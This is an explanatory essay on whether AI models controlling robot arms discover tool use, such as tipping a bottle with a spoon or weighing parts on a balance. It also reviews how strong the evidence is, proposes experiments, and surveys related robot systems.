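In the spoon episode, the instruction was to put a mustard bottle in a bowl. The model calculated that the gripper would stop 4 cm short of the bottle's cap, then wrote, "Maybe I can use the wooden spoon as a tool". The arm picked up the spoon, tipped the bottle over towards itself, and took hold of the cap, which was now within reach.

Tipping is a good choice for a tall object. A hypothetical 18 cm bottle that falls towards the robot brings its cap about 18 cm closer, much more than the missing 4 cm. But the spoon has to pull from the far side, near the top, because a pull near the base may only slide the bottle along the table. As with a stick and a ball, the robot has to get the spoon behind the bottle without knocking it away.

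Bagherieh and colleagues describe a general pattern behind such episodes. The model first judges how far out of reach the object is. It then looks for something long enough to cover the distance, works out whether to pull or push, and puts the tool down once the object is close enough to grasp. They compare this to how New Caledonian crows choose sticks long enough to reach food. Unlike Olivia's program, the model had no template of a hand to compare the spoon with.

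In another episode, the model was told to sort metal corner brackets by weight, and it used a balance scale that the instruction didn't mention. A balance shows only which of two loads is heavier, so the robot has to compare the brackets in pairs, and sorting four of them could take five weighings. The model had much less to work out than with the spoon, because a balance is made for comparing weights. This is also a different kind of tool use, because weighing provides information about the brackets without changing them, like the stick the wild gorilla used to test the depth of a pool.

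The model worked around its limits in other ways that don't quite count as tool use. A pomegranate was too wide for the gripper, so the arm pressed it against the wall of a crate and rolled it up and over the rim. The crate stayed where it was, so the robot wasn't moving one object to change another. In another case, the arm couldn't grip an upturned bowl on top of a bin, so it slid a plate against the side of the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. The robot did move a second object here, but only to put the bowl's destination in a better place.

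### When the instruction names the tool

One of the twelve counted tasks involved a tool from the start, because the instruction was to use the spatula to push four cubes into a straight row. The AI model succeeded in all nine trials and the two trained policies in none. The model took about ten minutes per trial, including about two minutes of movement. Its success is good evidence that it can handle a tool, since it had to grip the spatula, place it behind the cubes and keep them in line. But the instruction specified which object to use and what to do with it.

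The spoon and the balance come from demonstrations outside the 108 trials. The researchers labelled the twelve tasks by the reasoning they require, such as comparing sizes or remembering a hidden object, and no label refers to choosing a tool. The 104 successes therefore don't measure how often the model would find a tool by itself.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for unprompted tool use is a handful of episodes that the researchers selected as examples. They don't report a success rate or how often the model failed to think of a tool when it needed one. A single success in an unknown number of attempts could come from a model that nearly always finds a suitable tool or from one that rarely does. The researchers claim only that the model "can at times improvise tool use".

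The researchers counted how often the model used other skills. They searched its programs and written reasoning in 1,200 simulated episodes and listed every skill that appeared in at least five episodes and at least two tasks. Tool use is not on the list. The model measured a container before putting something into it in 66% of episodes and lined up its grip with the object in 61%. It pushed an object in 4% and dragged one along a surface in 1%.

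This could mean that the model used a tool in fewer than five of the 1,200 episodes, that it did so in only one task, or that the search did not include tool use. The tasks also involved picking up and placing objects, so most probably gave the model no reason to use a tool. A useful test would put targets out of reach in many different scenes and count how often the model fetched something to help, how often it gave up, and how often it fetched a tool it didn't need.

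Despite the missing numbers, the spoon episode shows deliberate tool use more clearly than most of the earlier cases, because the model wrote down the problem and the plan before the arm touched the spoon.

### Other tests of general models on robots

Results from other laboratories make it doubtful that general models will reliably carry out such plans. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 trials with GPT-6 Astra, mostly without demonstrations. On real robots the model completed simple pick-and-place tasks reliably, but its overall success rate without demonstrations was 40%. On simulated tasks that required precise combinations of movement and rotation, the rate was 11.1%. The model generally understood what the tasks required but had difficulty turning this into physically possible movements, so a robot could choose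 a suitable tool and still fail to use it correctly.

Different tasks and models may explain part of the gap to Apple's 96%, but the software around the model matters too. GPT-6 Astra moved the arm one shift and rotation at a time, while Apple's system lets the model write programs that calculate whole movements. Bagherieh and colleagues report a similar contrast between their own system and NVIDIA's Astranomy, which allows only small steps and no code. With Opus 5.5 on the same 30 simulated tasks, their system succeeded in 84.7% of episodes and Astranomy in 25.3%.

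### In what sense the model discovered anything

The spoon episode meets all three conditions for calling behaviour emergent. Nobody rewarded the model for using the spoon, showed it how, or wrote a routine for it. But its training included a vast amount of human writing and images, where tools appear throughout and people use broom handles to fetch things from under sofas. The general idea that a long object extends reach was therefore very probably available to the model before anyone connected it to a robot.

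The model could not have recalled the rest, because no text could have contained the facts that this bottle was 4 cm out of reach and this spoon was long enough, or where the arm had to hold the spoon. The plan depended on these facts, which the model found by measuring and calculating.

Pretrained knowledge can also help because it covers more than physics. Deng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cut a cake without a knife. A plate and a dustpan both have a suitable edge, so a robot that judged only by shape might choose either. A model that has learned about kitchens from people will prefer the plate.

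The infants with the rake and the players of the Virtual Tools game also had earlier knowledge, so if such knowledge ruled out discovery, few human uses of a tool would count as discovery. But the model had little left to discover in the simpler sense of finding out that moving one object can move another. It applied a familiar idea to an unfamiliar scene, much as the hide-and-seek players with pretrained models did when they built shelters.

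### An experiment to separate recall from discovery

To find out whether such a model can also work out a coupling for itself, researchers would need to test it on a coupling that its training data can't have described. They could put four identical blocks on a table and a ball behind a transparent screen. A hidden mechanism would connect one of the blocks to the ball, so that sliding that block moves the ball in the same or the opposite direction. A computer would choose the block and the direction at random before every trial, and the robot would have to bring the ball to a mark.

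With eight possible arrangements, a model that had to choose a block and a direction without testing would be right in about 5 of 40 trials. A model that worked out the coupling would slide each block a little, watch the ball, and need at most four tests before using the right block correctly. The same model should also do the task with an ordinary stick, to rule out poor control of the arm as the cause of any failure.

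A second version could use familiar-looking objects that behave unexpectedly, such as a spoon that looks wooden but bends like rubber. Akbulut and colleagues already use a program that changes one property of a simulated tool at a time. Researchers could first show the model a picture and ask what each object would do. Trials in which it predicted wrongly would be the informative ones, because success would then depend on what it learned by trying the objects. Tests such as *PhysToolBench* (2025) measure only what an AI model already understands about physical tools.

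The evidence is mixed. In the puzzle-box test, Opus 5.5, the model that used the spoon, did much worse when it couldn't see the locks, while GPT-6 Astra coped. But GPT-6 Astra failed at something similar in a simulated apartment. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a robot controlled by the model kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, while the sink overflowed. It also opened a refrigerator, but the door blocked its free arm, and when it let go to reach the food, the door swung shut. In both cases, the robot repeated the same movement with small adjustments.

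The researchers describe these episodes as few and qualitative. Still, the tap episode suggests that recall is less of a shortcut than it seems. The model has surely read many descriptions of people turning taps, but it couldn't learn from them how the handle in front of it moved. The researchers didn't see this weakness on standard benchmarks, where the model could first study recordings of successful attempts.

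In other episodes, a model did learn from contact. In one of Bagherieh and colleagues' simulated tasks, something blocked the arm on its way to a shelf. The model concluded that there was another shelf just outside the cameras' view and approached from a different angle. In another task, a heavy drill kept slipping out of the gripper until the model closed the fingers just below the drill's head, so that the head rested on them. In both cases the model used information from a failed action, as the hidden mechanism would require.

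### Practice stored as notes and code

In the experiments described so far, the model started every episode with no memory of earlier ones, so if it used a spoon successfully in one episode, it had to come up with the idea again in the next. Bagherieh and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 a folder where it could keep whatever it found useful. It usually kept a file of notes on what had worked and what had failed, and a collection of Python programs.

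The test covered 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. For each task, the model practised in rounds of four attempts, each with a different arrangement of objects. After each round it was told which attempts had succeeded, compared the records and revised the folder. It could stop once it rated its performance as reliable, and had at most 48 attempts. Practice raised the success rate on new arrangements from 26.4% to 84.1%.

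In one task, the robot had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instruction didn't mention that the tile had to be the right way up. After one attempt failed and another succeeded, the model compared the last pictures of both and saw that a red symbol was at the top in one and at the bottom in the other. It traced the difference to which end of the tile the arm had gripped, and wrote down which end was the top. After the next round, it added a rule about when to open the gripper, and every later practice attempt succeeded.

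The model learns by trial and error, but its neural network stays the same. Everything it learns is in the folder and would be lost if someone deleted the files. Like Stoytchev's affordance table, the folder stores the results of attempts in a readable form. But the table could hold only a robot's movements and their effects on a puck, while the folder can hold any rule the model can put into words or code.

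By giving the files to weaker models, the researchers showed that the files contain much of the benefit of practice. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached a success rate of 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% with the folder that Opus 5.5 had written. As long as the model knew the restriction while practising, it did about as well with code alone (81.0%) as with notes alone (82.2%).

To get the 84.1%, the researchers ran the whole practice five times for each task, picked the run that did best on one set of arrangements and reported its results on another. A robot that practised only once would probably do somewhat worse. The model also received a description of each scene and of how the task would be scored, so it didn't have to work out the goal from its results alone.

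In a second experiment, the model attempted each of the 42 tasks only once, in random order, and kept only lessons that might help with other tasks. Its success rate over all tasks rose to 57.6%. After just the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it hadn't yet attempted, rose from 24% to 47%. Much of what it wrote down was about its own body, such as the limits of its arms and how to judge distances without depth measurements. The researchers tried only one task order, which could have affected the results.

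Neither experiment was about tools, and Bagherieh and colleagues don't report whether the model discovered any through practice. But the mahjong example includes the steps a robot would need to discover one: noticing that a small difference between two attempts decided the result, finding its cause and keeping the lesson.

### Robots that improvise after training on robot data

Similar reports have begun to appear about policies trained on robot data. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from the robotics start-up Generalist AI, presents a model that controls a robot after receiving a short recording of someone doing a task. The company says the model can improvise and use tools that are new to it, such as a brush or a dustpan. Wired's *I Saw the Future of AI in a Robot That Can Learn* gives a reporter's eyewitness account of one of the company's arms improvising with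 a banana as a tool.

According to IoT Tech News, Generalist AI did not add any training objective to encourage improvisation. If so, the use of the brush was emergent in that nobody directly rewarded it. But the recordings such a model learns from may well include people using brushes, and the recording at the start of a task can show what to do. As with the spoon, there is no published rate for improvisation. The figures in eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* instead measure how well the robot copies a task. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten simple tasks after one demonstration, and in 83% after ten small updates to the network using five minutes of data.

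Generalist AI's previous model, GEN-1, provides a borderline example. The Robot Report describes a robot that sorts car parts and sometimes ends up with a poor grip on a washer. It can push the washer partly into a slit to get a better hold. The slit acts as a second hand, but like the wall of the crate it doesn't move, so by the definition used here it isn't a tool.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a successor to π0.5, can combine skills from different tasks and operate kitchen appliances that are new to it. However, it follows instructions given in words, so this is closer to the spatula task than to the spoon.

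Tests of humanoid robots have also shown the difference between a trained habit and choosing a tool for a reason. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) tested seven policies on picking a suitable tool, lifting it and using it to complete a task. The policies were sensitive to unfamiliar-looking tools. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, the policies still carried on with the original task.
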